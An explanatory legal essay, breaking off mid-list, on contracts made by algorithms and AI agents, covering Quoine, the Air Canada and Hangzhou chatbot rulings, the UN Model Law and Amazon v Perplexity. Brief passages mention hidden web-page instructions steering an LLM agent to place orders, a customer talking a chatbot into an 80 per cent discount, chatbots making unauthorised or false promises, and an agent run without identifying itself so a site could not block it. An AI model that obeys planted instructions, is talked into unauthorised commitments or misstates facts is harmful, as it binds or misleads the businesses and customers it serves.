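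The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm and had not bargained for a right to review the results. Quoine was careless, and Thorley listed seven precautions it had failed to take, including a clause allowing it to reverse abnormal trades. Other exchanges had such clauses, and Quoine added one in September 2017. A risk notice on its website already mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that it was not part of the contract.

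Lord Mance answered that courts had developed the law of mistake even though people could deal with most mistakes by contract. He added that a mouse chewing through a cable could have caused the same trades without anyone being at fault. He would have protected third parties by refusing to undo a trade where their rights were at stake. That safeguard is important when programs resell so quickly. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, although nobody argued that this should prevent the reversal.

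The majority's argument is strongest as a point about risk between professional traders, who can read an exchange's rules before deciding whether to trade there. Lord Mance's test is better for finding out whether someone took advantage of a mistake, because it uses the evidence that would matter most if people had made the trades.

### A price that no one coded

Suppose B2C2 replaces its software with an LLM agent and tells it to keep quoting prices and make a profit. When the other orders run out, the agent offers ether at 10 bitcoin, a price nobody at B2C2 chose, and Pulsar's account buys it.

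The majority's reasoning on formation would mostly still apply, since the majority accepted that people can make contracts without knowing the terms. However, Menon described the parties as content with whatever the algorithms did, at least within their "programmed parameters". If B2C2 had set no limits on the agent's prices, it could try to use that phrase to escape a bad trade.

A court cannot trace the quote of 10 bitcoin back to a programmer's reasons, because no one programmed the agent to make it. The model's developer may never have heard of B2C2. Boonen wrote the goal, but he need not have thought about other traders' mistakes. If the court looks only for a programmer who planned to exploit a mistake, it will not find one, and B2C2 will keep the bitcoin. Companies could then avoid the law of mistake by giving their software vaguer instructions. Low and Mik had warned against a similar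 result, in which using an algorithm would make a party immune from the doctrine.

The majority's argument works only if a person decided in advance how the program would respond. The program doesn't have to be strictly deterministic. An engineer can remove the random element from a language model's sampling, so that in principle the same input always gives the same output, but nobody will have chosen the price. If Boonen had programmed his old software to pick a random price between 9 and 11 bitcoin, it would not have been deterministic, but a court could still ask him why he chose that range. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake, combines repeatability with advance decision. It defines deterministic algorithms by their repeatable outputs, but also describes them as applying pre-programmed rules to reach pre-set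 conclusions.

The majority's view that there was no mistake about a term has the same weakness. Suppose Pulsar also uses an LLM agent, and the agent misreads 10 bitcoin as 0.10. Menon could say that the programs in Quoine had done exactly what their programmers intended, but no one programmed Pulsar's agent to misread a price. A court would have to decide whether the agent's misreading counts as Pulsar's mistake.

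Part of the majority's test would still apply. If Boonen told the agent to look for other traders' errors and profit from them, or watched it doing so and let it continue, the court could rely on what he knew. It might also find that he ought to have expected an agent told to make money to do this, but that finding would help Pulsar only in equity, and only if Boonen had also acted unconscionably.

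The case would be harder if the agent's log contained "this buyer has probably made an error". Thorley left open how courts should treat a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". He quoted a prediction by Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court that judges would learn to identify the governing mind of a robot, as they already do for companies. On that approach, the log might count as B2C2's knowledge, the kind of result DeMott warns against.

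Lord Mance's test avoids most of these difficulties because it does not depend on how the program works. A reasonable trader who saw ether selling for 10 bitcoin when the going rate was 0.04 would suspect an error, whether the price came from a line of code or from a language model.

Lord Mance's test would help less in the case of the web shop whose agent sold a coat at half price. Shops often hold sales, so a reasonable customer might see nothing wrong. The error would also be harder to identify, because a sales agent that gives an unwise discount may be working normally, whereas Quoine's system had plainly broken down. The court would probably have to ask instead whether the shop could have meant to sell at that price. Lord Mance also relied on B2C2 having recognised the error at once, and left open what should happen if a party merely ought to have recognised it. That could be common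 if nobody reads an agent's records for weeks.

### Law reform after the ruling

The Law Commission of England and Wales considered similar problems when it advised the government on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out some or all of an agreement automatically. It concluded in November 2021 that existing law can support them, according to its *Smart contracts* page. *Smart Contracts Practical Tips from the Law Commissions Advice to Government* (Castle, 2022) uses the facts of Quoine to illustrate a contract between two programs, and reports that the Commission found the common law flexible enough, with some complications. The law firm Burges Salmon cites Quoine for the view that courts will look to the programmer to decide the intention behind a smart contract, but only where the algorithm is deterministic. The firm expects the courts to work out other risks case by case.

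Menon thought legislation might eventually be appropriate but saw no need for it in 2020. Article 8 of the UN Model Law on Automated Contracting, which depends on what each party could reasonably have expected, is closer to Lord Mance's approach than to the majority's.

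## Two chatbot promises: Air Canada and the Hangzhou court

Most customers meet a company's software in a chat window. The chatbot may describe a refund policy or offer a payment that no employee has approved, and the customer may act on its reply. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had relied on a wrong answer from its chatbot. In December 2025, a court in Hangzhou, China, rejected a claim against a company whose chatbot had promised a user 100,000 yuan. The two rulings don't conflict, because the claims and the evidence were very different and neither ruling enforced a chatbot's words as a contract.

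### A refund within 90 days

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares (reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family). The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the lower rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket being issued. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not consider such requests after travel.

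Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38. An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the two had discussed applying after the flight. Moffatt applied within a week, and the airline refused. In February 2023, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

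Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Some later accounts attribute the separate-entity argument to the airline, but it was Rivers's paraphrase of a defence that the airline never explained. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

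Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that does not depend on a contractual promise. The claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made carelessly, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

Rivers found that Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling a service to a consumer, and that it had not taken reasonable care. The airline did not explain why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. The airline also relied on its tariff, which contains its contract terms, but did not supply the relevant part. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages,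 or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Because the tribunal relied on this ground, it did not decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put claimants where they would have been without the statement, whereas damages for breach of contract give them the value of the promise. Both measures gave the same amount here because Rivers treated the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights. The decision is therefore easy to misread as enforcing the chatbot's promise.

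In a commentary on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) reads the decision as an incremental step from earlier law, which had focused on liability for pre-programmed tools. The evidence does not show that the tribunal took that step, because Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the reply may have been stock text written by an employee. Rivers's reasoning about responsibility would also cover an LLM chatbot, but carelessness could be harder to prove against a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly. The decision also does not bind the courts, since it is a small-claims decision.

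### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou case did involve a large language model, which was the defendant's own and ran its general-purpose chatbot app. On 29 June 2025, a user named Liang asked the app about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the university's campuses. According to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the provincial legal newspaper 浙江法治报, Liang disputed the answer, but the app repeated it and offered him 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong. When he supplied the university's own admissions information, the app generated an admission of the error and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

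The court had announced the result in December 2025 but not published the full judgment when King & Wood Mallesons, a law firm, described the case in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The main issue was whether the promise was the company's declaration of intent. In Chinese law, this means an outward expression of a person's intention to bring about a legal result, such as an offer to sell. The court gave four reasons for holding that it was not:

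- An AI system is not a legal person and cannot serve as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate its own intention.
- Given general social attitudes and trade practice, Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

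The first reason doesn't settle much by itself, since a ticket machine is not a legal person either and still sells tickets for its owner. The second matters more for other cases. A shop that sets up a chatbot to quote prices is using it to communicate with buyers, whereas the Hangzhou company was not using its app that way when the app offered Liang money.

However, it is unclear how specific the company's intention must be. According to CTILS, the court found no evidence that the company had used the app to express a "specific intention" to pay compensation. If a shop must have intended the particular discount, its LLM chatbot could hardly ever bind it to an act the shop hadn't specified, such as selling the coat at half price. UETA leaves the same question open.

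### What the company had to do

Liang also claimed that the false information had harmed him. The court treated the app as a service, not a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. The court reasoned, among other things, that a general chatbot has no specific use against which to test its quality, and that its provider cannot foresee or control everything it generates. Liang alleged only financial loss, so he had to show that the company had breached a duty of care.

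The court described three parts to that duty. The company had to screen strictly for content that the law prohibits. It had to warn users prominently that answers might be wrong, with more immediate warnings where important interests were at stake. It also had to use the industry's usual methods of improving accuracy, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. A false answer about a campus was not prohibited content, so it did not in itself put the company at fault.

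The company had put warnings on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and had used retrieval-augmented generation. The court held that these measures amounted to reasonable care. Liang said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing the claim, but he did not prove any loss. The court also found that the false information had not materially affected his decision about where to apply; he had disputed it during the conversation. Neither side appealed.

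### Why Moffatt won and Liang lost

Moffatt's only claim was about a misleading statement. Liang made a similar claim, also tried to enforce a promise, and lost on both. The fairest comparison is therefore between their claims about misleading information. Moffatt proved reliance and a loss, but Liang proved neither and so might have lost in British Columbia too.

The subject of each statement also mattered. Air Canada decides when it gives refunds, so customers have good reason to trust the refund information on its website. The Hangzhou company had no special knowledge of the university's campuses. Its app's offer of compensation did concern the company's own money, but the company provided the app to answer questions and generate text, not to settle claims.

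The China Consumers Association makes a similar distinction. *AI客服承诺不实怎么办* (齐, 2026) reports that the association regards the output of a merchant's own chatbot as part of the merchant's service, but says a third party's general-purpose AI usually cannot make commitments for the merchant. On that view, a traveller who asks a general chatbot about Air Canada's refunds has no statement from Air Canada to rely on.

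The effect of the warnings is harder to judge. The Hangzhou company displayed them in several places, but the Canadian decision mentions only the link to the correct policy. A notice that answers may be wrong would have helped Air Canada argue that Moffatt should have checked. But Rivers did not think customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another, as a general notice would require them to do. Such a notice makes more sense on an app that answers questions about everything than on an airline's own help desk.

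A German court has since taken a stricter view of a company's responsibility for its chatbot. The AI chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, answered questions by describing the two managing directors as medical specialists. They did not hold the titles it gave them, according to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026). On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*.

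A consumer association brought the claim under competition law, so no patient had to prove a loss. This case, too, left open whether a chatbot's offer can form a contract. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) records that the judgment was not final in June 2026 and that the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

### When a discount or refund offer would bind

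A large advantage of a contract claim is that the customer does not have to prove the company was careless. A company could take every precaution the Hangzhou court wanted and still owe the discount. But the customer does have to show that the chatbot's message was the company's offer or became a term of the sale.

Li Peiran, a judge's assistant at a Beijing court, explained when a chatbot's promises bind an online shop in *电商智能客服的承诺算不算数？* (2026), a 北京日报 article for online shoppers. The article is not a ruling, but its approach is close to the common law's objective test. Li would first ask whether the shop itself had deployed the chatbot to deal with customers. The message must also be definite. An offer of a full refund for goods damaged in transit can bind the shop, but an offer to try to sort something out cannot. A court should read the message together with the product page, the order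 terms and any later messages, and should not hold the shop fully responsible for an obvious error that the customer knew or should have known about.

齐 also describes a complaint about a used-car app that would be strong on these points. In April 2026, a buyer paid a 2,000-yuan deposit after the app's official chatbot said the 28,700-yuan price included the transfer and registration fees. The sales staff then asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. The chatbot's reply came through the seller's own channel before the buyer paid, it concerned a definite price, and nothing about it looked like a mistake.

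The timing of a promise is especially important in common-law countries, where a promise normally binds only if the other side gives something in return (consideration). A customer who accepts a discount before buying gives the purchase price, but one who is promised a refund by a chatbot after paying may have given nothing for it. Chinese law does not require consideration. Moffatt received the chatbot's reply before buying the tickets, and could have argued that the right to a later refund was part of the deal. Air Canada could have answered that the reply only described its policy, and that the tariff contained the actual terms.

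The customer must also have been entitled to take the offer seriously. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a British customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small business's chatbot to create a discount and raise it to 80 per cent. The checkout did not accept the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. The dispute is known only from a social media post, and no court ruled on it.

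Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should generally bind businesses to such promises, because they choose and supervise the chatbot while customers cannot tell which promises it is allowed to make. She would not let a standard disclaimer defeat the claim. This is a good argument for a customer who asks about a sale and gets a plausible answer, though it assumes that apparent authority can apply to software. It is much weaker for someone who has talked a chatbot into an 80 per cent discount and seen the checkout reject the code. That customer had good reason to suspect that the business had not agreed, and the law of unilateral mistake would probably defeat the claim as well.

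The harder cases involve discounts that look normal. 人民日报's *被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？* (2026) reports that a man selling a sound card on a second-hand platform agreed to let the platform's AI deal with buyers. He had listed the card at 1,000 yuan, but the AI agreed to 400 when a buyer haggled. He noticed only after the buyer had placed the order, which he then closed. Second-hand sellers often accept low offers, so the buyer had little reason to suspect a mistake, and the seller had put the AI in charge of the conversation. If the buyer had sued, the seller's best argument would have been that he had agreed to let the AI answer buyers but not set the price, though the buyer could not have seen that limit.

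Customers' expectations may also change. A voluntary Chinese standard on combining human and AI customer service took effect on 1 September 2026. One of its drafters, Wu Yansong, says that businesses cannot refuse to honour a chatbot's promise just by claiming that AI answers do not represent the company. That is his own view of the law. He also expects courts to use the standard as evidence of normal industry practice, according to 法治日报's *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施 AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (2026). The Hangzhou court relied partly on trade practice when it held that Liang could not reasonably trust the promise. As more shops let chatbots handle prices and refunds, that reason will weaken in cases about a shop's own chatbot.

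Customers also need a record of what the chatbot wrote, and Moffatt had kept a screenshot. An LLM chatbot may not give the same answer twice, so a customer without a screenshot might have to rely on the company's log of the conversation.

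## The UN Model Law on Automated Contracting

The judges in Quoine disagreed about what should happen when a program makes a deal that its user never expected and the other side should have realized this. The UN Model Law on Automated Contracting has an article on that situation, one of ten on using software to form and perform contracts. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which prepares treaties and model legislation to bring countries' commercial laws closer together, adopted the Model Law on 11 July 2024. The General Assembly recommended it to all states without a vote that December (UN General Assembly, *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024).

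A model law is a template for legislators and binds no one until a state enacts it, and the state can change the wording or leave articles out. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a Guide to Enactment, which explains each article and the reasons for it. The Guide is not law, but courts in an enacting state would have good reason to consult it because article 3 requires them to consider the need for uniform interpretation.

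### No recorded enactment

UNCITRAL's (2026) table of states that have enacted its model laws had no column for the Model Law on Automated Contracting as of 1 September 2026. It therefore lists no enactments, although a state could have enacted the Model Law without appearing there. In Mauritius, the *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (Parliament of Mauritius, 2026) recognises contracts formed through "automated message systems". That term comes from UNCITRAL's 2005 convention on electronic communications, so the Act may draw more on the convention than on the Model Law.

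The Commonwealth adopted a Model Law on Digital Trade in September 2025. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, it is meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the Model Law on Automated Contracting. It is also a template, so each of the 56 members would still have to legislate. States are usually slow to adopt such texts. UNCITRAL counts only 13 states with legislation based on its 2017 model law on electronic transferable records, such as electronic bills of lading.

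### Validity without human review

Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The drafters added "necessary" so that supervision alone would not exclude a system from the definition. A shopping program is an automated system under the Model Law even if its user approves a purchase first, whereas under UETA it is not an electronic agent for that purchase.

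Article 1 also covers deterministic and non-deterministic systems. The Guide describes AI systems as performing actions to reach predefined objectives, rather than simply performing predefined actions, which fits an LLM agent well. Its use of "deterministic" to mean "rule-based" is less accurate, since a language model can be repeatable without following written rules. This does not affect which systems are covered, because article 1 includes every combination.

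Article 5 bars a court from denying a contract validity or enforceability "on the sole ground" that no person reviewed the actions that formed it. Section 14 of UETA is similar, but article 5 also protects individual actions taken while performing a contract, such as an insurer's software rejecting a claim. As under E-SIGN, a court can still refuse enforcement on other grounds, for instance because the parties had agreed that a person must approve each order. Article 2 also gives priority to consumer protection law.

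Under Article 10, unless another law provides otherwise, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule "on the sole ground that it used an automated system". If a supplier's software agent cancels a promised delivery, the supplier is in breach. The drafters considered requiring a system's operator to make sure that the system complies with the law, but they dropped the idea, partly because the operator may be a hosting company that is not a party to the contract.

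### Who uses a hosted system

Article 7 first applies any attribution procedure the parties have agreed to, for example in a long-term supply contract or by accepting a trading platform's rules. If there is no such procedure, article 7 attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and a court may not deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. The rule therefore covers unspecified acts directly, whereas UETA's section 9 leaves them to existing law.

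Suppose a furniture maker rents a purchasing agent from a software company, which runs it on its own servers and can replace the underlying model. According to the Guide, a court should look for the person with the strongest link to the action. The court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the particular action, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is usual in the trade or between the parties. The orders here are the furniture maker's, because it put the agent to work, sets its budget and receives the goods. The software company does not become the user merely by hosting the agent.

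The furniture maker may have a claim against the software company if the software agent is faulty, but the Model Law leaves that claim to other law. It also doesn't change agency law. If a clerk starts the software agent on a company's behalf, ordinary agency rules still determine whether that company is bound.

Some factors may link a deal to the user and others to the provider when the provider has its own interest in it. For example, the provider of a free shopping agent might earn commission from certain retailers. A user who asks for running shoes and gets an overpriced pair from one of those retailers probably still has the strongest link to the purchase. If the agent also buys insurance that the user never mentioned and that earns the provider a large commission, the user's link to the insurance is weaker. The Guide does not rank the factors, so a court would have to weigh the provider's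 control and profit against the user's decision to deploy the agent.

Article 7 attributes the software's action to a person, but other law determines the consequences. The drafters also considered a rule on how to establish what a party knew or intended when its software acted. One suggestion, which resembles the programmer test in Quoine, was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation. The drafters left the matter to judges because the legal requirements and possible circumstances vary widely.

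### An order for 40,000 units

The furniture maker's agent buys metal brackets at €5 each. Its past orders ranged from 300 to 500 brackets, so none cost more than €2,500. One night it orders 40,000 for €200,000, and the seller accepts.

If the parties have not agreed on a procedure, article 7 attributes the order to the furniture maker, even though the order is 80 times the largest previous one and no employee saw it. Article 5 prevents the furniture maker from arguing that the contract is invalid merely because no human reviewed it.

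The furniture maker's best defence is article 8, if its state has enacted that optional article. The starting point is that a business bears the risk of what its system does. Article 8 makes an exception by preventing the other party from relying on an action if two conditions are both met:

- The party to which the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

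The first condition is objective, so the furniture maker's own surprise is not enough to meet it. An order for 40,000 brackets looks unexpected compared with past orders of 300 to 500. The furniture maker would be in a weaker position if it had told the agent to stock up whenever the price fell below €6.

Assuming that the first condition is met, the result depends on what the seller knew or should have known:

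| The seller's position | Second condition | Can the seller rely on the order? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee reads the order and tells a colleague that it must be a mistake | Met, through actual knowledge | No |
| Nobody reads it closely, but the seller filled all the earlier orders | Probably met, because a reasonable seller would have noticed | Probably not |
| The seller filled the earlier orders, but the furniture maker's manager recently mentioned a large new factory | Probably not met | Probably |
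| The seller has never dealt with the furniture maker and often fills orders of this size | Not met | Yes |

A cautious seller might ask whether the quantity is right. The order is no longer unexpected if a manager at the furniture maker confirms it, but the seller learns very little if the same agent does, because whatever caused the first message may also have caused the second. A seller who knows that software sent the reply should ask for a person to confirm the quantity.

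Smaller departures are harder to judge. An order for 1,200 brackets is less than two and a half times the previous maximum, and a growing business might well need that many. Even if the furniture maker could not have expected the order, the seller could easily have thought that the furniture maker did expect it.

When article 8 applies, the seller cannot enforce the order for €200,000. The article does not replace the order with one for 400 brackets, determine who pays for returning goods already delivered, or allocate the burden of proof. A buyer who fails to meet the article's conditions can still rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which article 8 preserves.

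Article 8 also covers unexpected actions caused by programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties. A user could therefore invoke it if a third party's hidden instructions on a web page caused an LLM agent to place an order. The user would still have to show that the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong.

### When the seller is software too

Suppose the seller's own program accepts the order at 2 am, within a second, and starts production without any employee knowing about it. Article 8 refers to the knowledge of "the other party", which is the company and not its program. The company therefore lacks actual knowledge unless a court treats information in the program as the company's knowledge.

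The second condition can still be met by what the seller should have known. According to the Guide, a court should consider a reasonable person in the same situation as the seller. It is unclear whether that person has the seller's sales records or was asleep when the order arrived. If the latter, sellers could improve their legal position by removing people from the order desk.

Article 10 doesn't fully solve this problem, because a seller that fails to notice a mistake has not necessarily broken any rule of law. A better argument rests on the Model Law's principle that contracts should not be treated differently solely because they are automated. Under article 3, courts must use such general principles to fill gaps. A clerk who had the past orders on screen would have questioned an order for 40,000 brackets, so a seller whose program had the same records should not be better off than one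 who employed a clerk.

The seller can reply that its customers choose an automated order desk for its speed and cannot expect it to behave like a clerk. This reply is less persuasive because checking need not be difficult. A fixed rule could hold any order more than ten times the customer's previous maximum until someone looked at it. If most sellers in the trade use such a rule, a seller without one could reasonably be expected to have known.

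An LLM agent on the seller's side might even record that the order is "probably an error" before accepting it. A court could treat the agent's log as evidence that the warning signs were visible in the seller's records, without having to decide whether the log counts as the company's knowledge, which is the question that worries DeMott.

Automation can also increase the cost of undoing a deal. If the seller's program has already bought €90,000 of steel for the brackets, the seller may be left with steel it doesn't need. Lord Mance would have refused to undo trades where third parties' rights were at stake. Article 8 has no safeguard for third parties' rights or the seller's own expenses, so the seller would have to find a remedy in other law.

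### When nobody knows the agent's ordinary range

The example is unusually easy because past orders ranged from 300 to 500 brackets. If the furniture maker switches to a new LLM agent that has never placed an order, or the software company replaces the model behind the old one, nobody knows what range of orders is normal for the system.

Article 8 measures what the user could reasonably have expected, which does not depend directly on that range. The Guide's relevant factors include the purpose of the contract, the type of transaction and past dealings. If the workshop uses 100 brackets a week, 40,000 would last more than seven years, and a court can see that the quantity is absurd without statistics about the agent. Information about how the system works may also be relevant, but the Guide acknowledges that users might not readily understand it.

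However, the result can depend on how a court describes the action. Suppose the furniture maker first tests the agent on 1,000 simulated orders, and three exceed 10,000 brackets. The agent will place about 1,000 real orders a year. If the test is representative, the furniture maker should expect about three orders that large each year, with about a 95 per cent chance of at least one. The seller will therefore argue that the furniture maker could have expected such an order eventually. The furniture maker will argue that it could not have expected this particular order, because any given order had only a 0.3 per cent chance of being so large.

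Neither description works for every case. If knowing that LLM agents sometimes do strange things were enough, article 8 would hardly ever protect users, although the Guide describes non-deterministic AI systems as its main focus. If only the particular order mattered, a company could ignore a known fault and still avoid responsibility for the results. The most sensible test is whether the user could have foreseen this kind of error happening often enough to call for a precaution. A furniture maker that knew about the three huge test orders and set no limit should probably lose.

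A furniture maker that ran no tests would know less, but that ignorance should not improve its legal position. The word "reasonably" in article 8 allows a court to consider what sensible testing would have revealed, though the article does not expressly require testing. Tests can also miss rare errors. Even if none of the 1,000 simulated orders had been huge, the true rate of huge orders could plausibly be as high as three in 1,000.

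A fixed limit outside the model is more useful. If the ordering channel blocks any order above 2,000 brackets, the furniture maker knows the maximum without understanding the model. An order for 40,000 could then get through only if the limit failed, and such an order would be much easier to call unexpected.

The second condition is often the bigger obstacle for users. Even if the web shop could not have expected its agent to sell a coat at half price, the customer probably had no reason to know that. The shop would then have to honour the price unless another law excused it.

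### Why the drafters left article 8 optional

All of article 8 is in square brackets, with a footnote marking it as an option for states that want a specific rule on unexpected actions. The drafters generally thought that existing law could deal with such actions. Some feared that a new rule would interfere with basic concepts of national contract law and with established trade practice. Others thought it could fill gaps in some countries, so the drafters included it.

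Article 8 also departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same contract law whatever medium the parties use. Under the Singapore rules applied in Quoine, it is not enough that the other side should have known of the mistake. If Singapore enacted article 8, a buyer whose software ordered 40,000 brackets by mistake would have to show only that the seller should have known, while a buyer whose clerk typed the same number into an email would still face the stricter rules.

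The different treatment is partly justified because a clerk can notice a wrong number before sending it, while the user of an LLM agent may not be able to. But the seller sees the same suspicious order in both cases. A state that finds article 8 fair should consider changing its law of mistake for everyone.

Kern warns in *From Code to Consent* that states may adopt the optional articles unevenly. The seller's right to €200,000 could then depend on which state's law governs the contract, the kind of uncertainty the Model Law is supposed to reduce. Translation into national legal terms could cause further differences. Kern still recommends enactment because the Model Law settles the basic validity of automated contracts while interfering little with national law.

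Kern also considers the criticism that the Model Law treats a simple ordering script and an advanced AI system alike. Kern answers that AI regulation partly deals with the higher risks and that businesses should assess the rest themselves. That answer is adequate for articles 5 and 7, since a seller needs to know who stands behind an order whatever software produced it. It is less convincing for article 8, where the type of system affects what its user could have expected. The existing wording allows a court to take that into account but gives little guidance on how.

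Article 7 puts the parties' agreement first, but small businesses may struggle to negotiate good attribution clauses. Kern suggests that states add protection through consumer law or the law on standard terms, and that international organisations supply model contracts. The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, has worked on both.

### Model rules for consumers' digital assistants

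In 2025, the European Law Institute published model rules for consumers who use AI "digital assistants" to make contracts. Like the Model Law, they are proposals without legal force, but they also regulate the contract between the consumer and the assistant's supplier, which the Model Law does not. According to the Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm a purchase or object to it, or to let them opt out entirely. Other articles deal with suppliers' conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about traders they know to be problematic.

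Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. Under the Model Law, such an action would still be attributed to the consumer, and article 8 would help the consumer only if the trader knew or should have known of the deviation. The Institute's summary of article 22 includes no condition about the trader's knowledge.

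Suppose a household's assistant usually buys two bags of dog food a month but orders 60 from a shop it has never used. The shop has no purchase history for the household and also sells to kennels. The household would probably have to pay under the UN text alone, but under article 22 it would have a good argument that the order was not its own. If that argument succeeded, the shop would lose a sale through no fault of its own.

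Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders at the Institute's launch event. She also thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too heavily. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, similarly warned that some provisions could hold back innovation. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* explains that the rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, which partly answers the concern about traders. If the shop can recover its loss from the supplier, the loss falls on the company best able to improve the assistant.

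Binding EU rules may follow. The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes it as aimed partly at AI agents.

### Draft terms for businesses

Businesses can agree on their own rules without waiting for legislation. Kern suggests a one-sentence clause that applies the Model Law to a supply contract. The Institute and UNCITRAL are preparing more detailed terms in a project due to end in March 2027. The 28 May 2026 version of *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that the Institute's governing bodies had not approved.

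The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The parties can choose to cover actions that fall outside the limits or purposes set in their contract, that they could not reasonably have expected, or that deviate from the settings or objectives the system's user chose. The first definition largely avoids the problem of an unknown range. If the contract limits each order to 2,000 brackets, an order for 40,000 is unexpected, but one for 1,900 is not, even if it is unusual.

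The third definition is risky for sellers because they may not be able to see the buyer's settings. It is also hard to apply when the buyer's goal is vague. If the furniture maker told its agent only to "keep enough brackets in stock", the parties could argue about whether 40,000 deviates from that goal.

The draft then gives four options for who bears the result:

- The user is not bound by an unexpected outcome.
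- The user can object promptly to an action it could not reasonably have expected, and both parties then review it and may agree that it does not bind the user.
- The user is not bound and must promptly say so, but can choose to accept the deal instead.
- The user can escape only by giving prompt notice, and otherwise stays bound.

None of these options depends on whether the other party knew or should have known about the problem. Article 8 would protect a seller that innocently accepted the order for 40,000 brackets, but that seller could lose the sale under three of the four options. The exception is the second option, under which the order stands unless the seller agrees to release the buyer.

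The third option could also let buyers speculate. The furniture maker can accept the 40,000 brackets if the market price rises the next morning and reject them if it falls. Requiring prompt notice limits this tactic but does not prevent it. The fourth option gives users the best reason to monitor their agents, though the draft does not specify whether "prompt" is measured from the order or from its discovery.

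Another draft term requires each party to make its system's settings match the limits in the contract. A furniture maker that forgot to enter the 2,000-bracket limit might therefore avoid being bound by the order but owe the seller compensation for breaching this term. This divides the loss sensibly, because the furniture maker could easily have prevented the error.

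## Agents that shop for a user: Amazon v Perplexity and records of authority

A seller usually cannot see what a user has told a shopping agent to do, and may not know that it is dealing with an agent. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that did not identify itself. The case led to the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and the main American anti-hacking statute, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The ruling is about access to computers, not contracts, but it treats the user as the person who acts, which makes a reliable record of what the user authorised more important.

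Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) recounts that Perplexity chose not to send a "user-agent string", a label that would have shown Amazon when the Assistant was active. Amazon said it would have used the label to block the Assistant. According to Mondaq, Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

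### How the Assistant reads a page

Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a stroller on Amazon. The process has four steps, as described by Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*:

1. Comet, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
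3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
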